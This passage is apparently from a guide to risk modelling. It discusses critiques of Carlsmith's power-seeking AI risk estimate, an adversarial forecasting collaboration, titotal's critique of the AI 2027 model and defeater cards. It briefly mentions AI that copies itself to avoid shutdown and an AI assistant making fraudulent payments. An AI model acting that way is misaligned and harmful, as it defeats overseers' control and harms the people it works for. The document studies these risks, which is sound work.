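Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, but Soares argues that people don't adjust the later ones enough. If the first four premises are true, whatever made them true may well make the fifth true too, so its probability should be high. He noticed the problem in his own estimates. He got a 77% chance of catastrophe from three premises, but 69% when he split the argument into six.

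The estimate also depends on which outcome is split into steps. Carlsmith splits catastrophe into six things that must all go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares suggests also listing what must go right for humanity to survive. In his illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

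Carlsmith replies that some claims do need many conditions. For example, the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should be tiny, and estimating it in one step could hide how much has to happen. He accepts that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, which makes his figure a lower bound, but he doubts that such scenarios account for most of the risk. He also offers a three-premise version that gives about 5%, though this is weak support because he tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions.

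*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that the opposite method, listing many alternative routes, can also mislead, by inflating the estimate. If an analyst lists ten independent routes to disaster and cautiously gives each a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Psychologists have also found that people tend to overestimate the chance of several things all happening, so splitting a claim could correct one bias while introducing another. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds little research on whether splitting questions improves forecasts.

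Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, gave separate estimates that multiplied to 0.4%, but he writes in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have predicted a couple of percent. He thinks the number of steps may have biased his answer downwards.

The superforecasters' figures show a similar gap. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for all six together was 1%. But such a gap can occur without any bias. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. Multiplying each forecaster's two figures gives 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median result is 18%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives only 4%.

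Modellers can therefore ask each expert for both the separate probabilities and a direct estimate of the conclusion, as the superforecasters' survey did. A large difference gives the expert a reason to reconsider how the steps depend on each other, though it doesn't show which answer is right.

Reviewers also pointed out scenarios that the premises neglected. Eli Lifland noted that people might release dangerous systems that don't look attractive. Another reviewer wanted more attention given to people voluntarily handing power to AI, and an anonymous computer scientist raised the connection between human misuse of AI and AI that itself seeks power.

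The 12 published reviews disagreed widely, with overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. But because he published the reviews, readers can see which premise each disagreement comes from.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

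In an adversarial collaboration, critics have to work with the people they disagree with, whereas commissioned reviewers can state an objection and leave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other 13 participants were specialists in the subject.

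The participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, preferably ones that would be settled by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
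| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The first two rows show little movement, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is not a good explanation, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

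The last row is the most useful for anyone building a risk model. At the end of the project, the two groups' estimates for 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Their estimates differed by only a third when the question covered a longer period and asked about "severe harm", which includes large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. Much of the disagreement therefore depended on the period and outcomes the organisers chose, and a risk model that stopped at 2100 would not have shown how much the groups agreed.

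The organisers had picked people who strongly disagreed about a subject with little decisive evidence, so argument may still work in other cases. For example, two teams who disagree about whether a payment provider belongs in a fraud model could ask the provider how often criminals attack it.

### Criticising a forecast's structure

A critic can be more effective when the model is open to inspection. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, along with a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. The model estimates a date rather than the likelihood or size of any harm, so it is not a risk model, but its structure can be wrong in similar ways.

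One version of the model extrapolated the length of tasks that AI could complete. It allowed for a curve on which each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start.

An example with invented figures shows why. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. An AI that starts at tasks of one hour needs 11 doublings to reach tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, which takes about 41 months. An AI that starts at one minute needs 17 doublings, which take 50 months. Starting 60 times lower therefore delays the result by only nine months, compared with three years if every doubling took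 six months.

More precise measurements of current AI would hardly have affected such a forecast, so the choice of curve needed strong support. Titotal argued that the choice had little support and that the model fitted past progress badly. Lifland, who had helped build the model, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the general approach. In December 2025 the group released a new model that gave later dates for fully automated coding, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

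The group had published its code and was willing to reply in detail. Without the code, titotal could have criticised the conclusion but would have struggled to find the part of the model's structure that produced it.

### Making objections count

Critics can have their own motives. Soares led an institute that had long warned of catastrophe from AI, and a company's rival might want to find fault with that company's risk model. Their objections can still be right, but motives affect which objections critics look for. This is another reason to include both critics and defenders of a model, as the NRC did for the Lewis committee.

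Criticism can also become a ritual in which a devil's advocate raises a few safe objections at every meeting and the group feels that it has faced a challenge. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are weak objections that make an argument look stronger when its developers rebut them.

Software makes it easy to produce objections in bulk. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated objections, called defeaters, to two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for equipment that protects a particle accelerator. Reviewers checked whether each objection explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Answering all 171 would take more than 85 hours at half an hour each, and the developer could overlook a serious objection among the trivial ones. Critics should therefore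 rank their objections, and the developer should have to answer the most serious first.

*Defeater Cards* proposes recording each defeater with the reason for including or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and how much damage it could do to the argument. A risk model could have a similar record for scenarios. These entries are invented for the fraud example:

| Proposed scenario | Decision | Reason | Reopen if |
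|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack the shared payment provider | Accepted | Adds $40 million to the expected yearly loss | The provider changes its defences |
| A fake video call persuades staff to approve a payment | Already included | The estimate for the third step counts all deceived staff | The source of that estimate changes |
| An employee uses AI to forge invoices | Rejected | Employees could already do this easily without AI | Investigators find a case in which AI made the difference |
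| An AI assistant makes fraudulent payments without any criminal | Outside the boundary | The model covers only misuse by people | No other risk model covers it |

Each entry should also record the critic, the person who made the decision and the date. The critic should be able to add a reply, because otherwise a developer could reject a scenario for a poor reason without challenge. If the developer rejects a scenario that could change whether the system meets a risk limit, someone outside the modelling team should have to approve the rejection before release.
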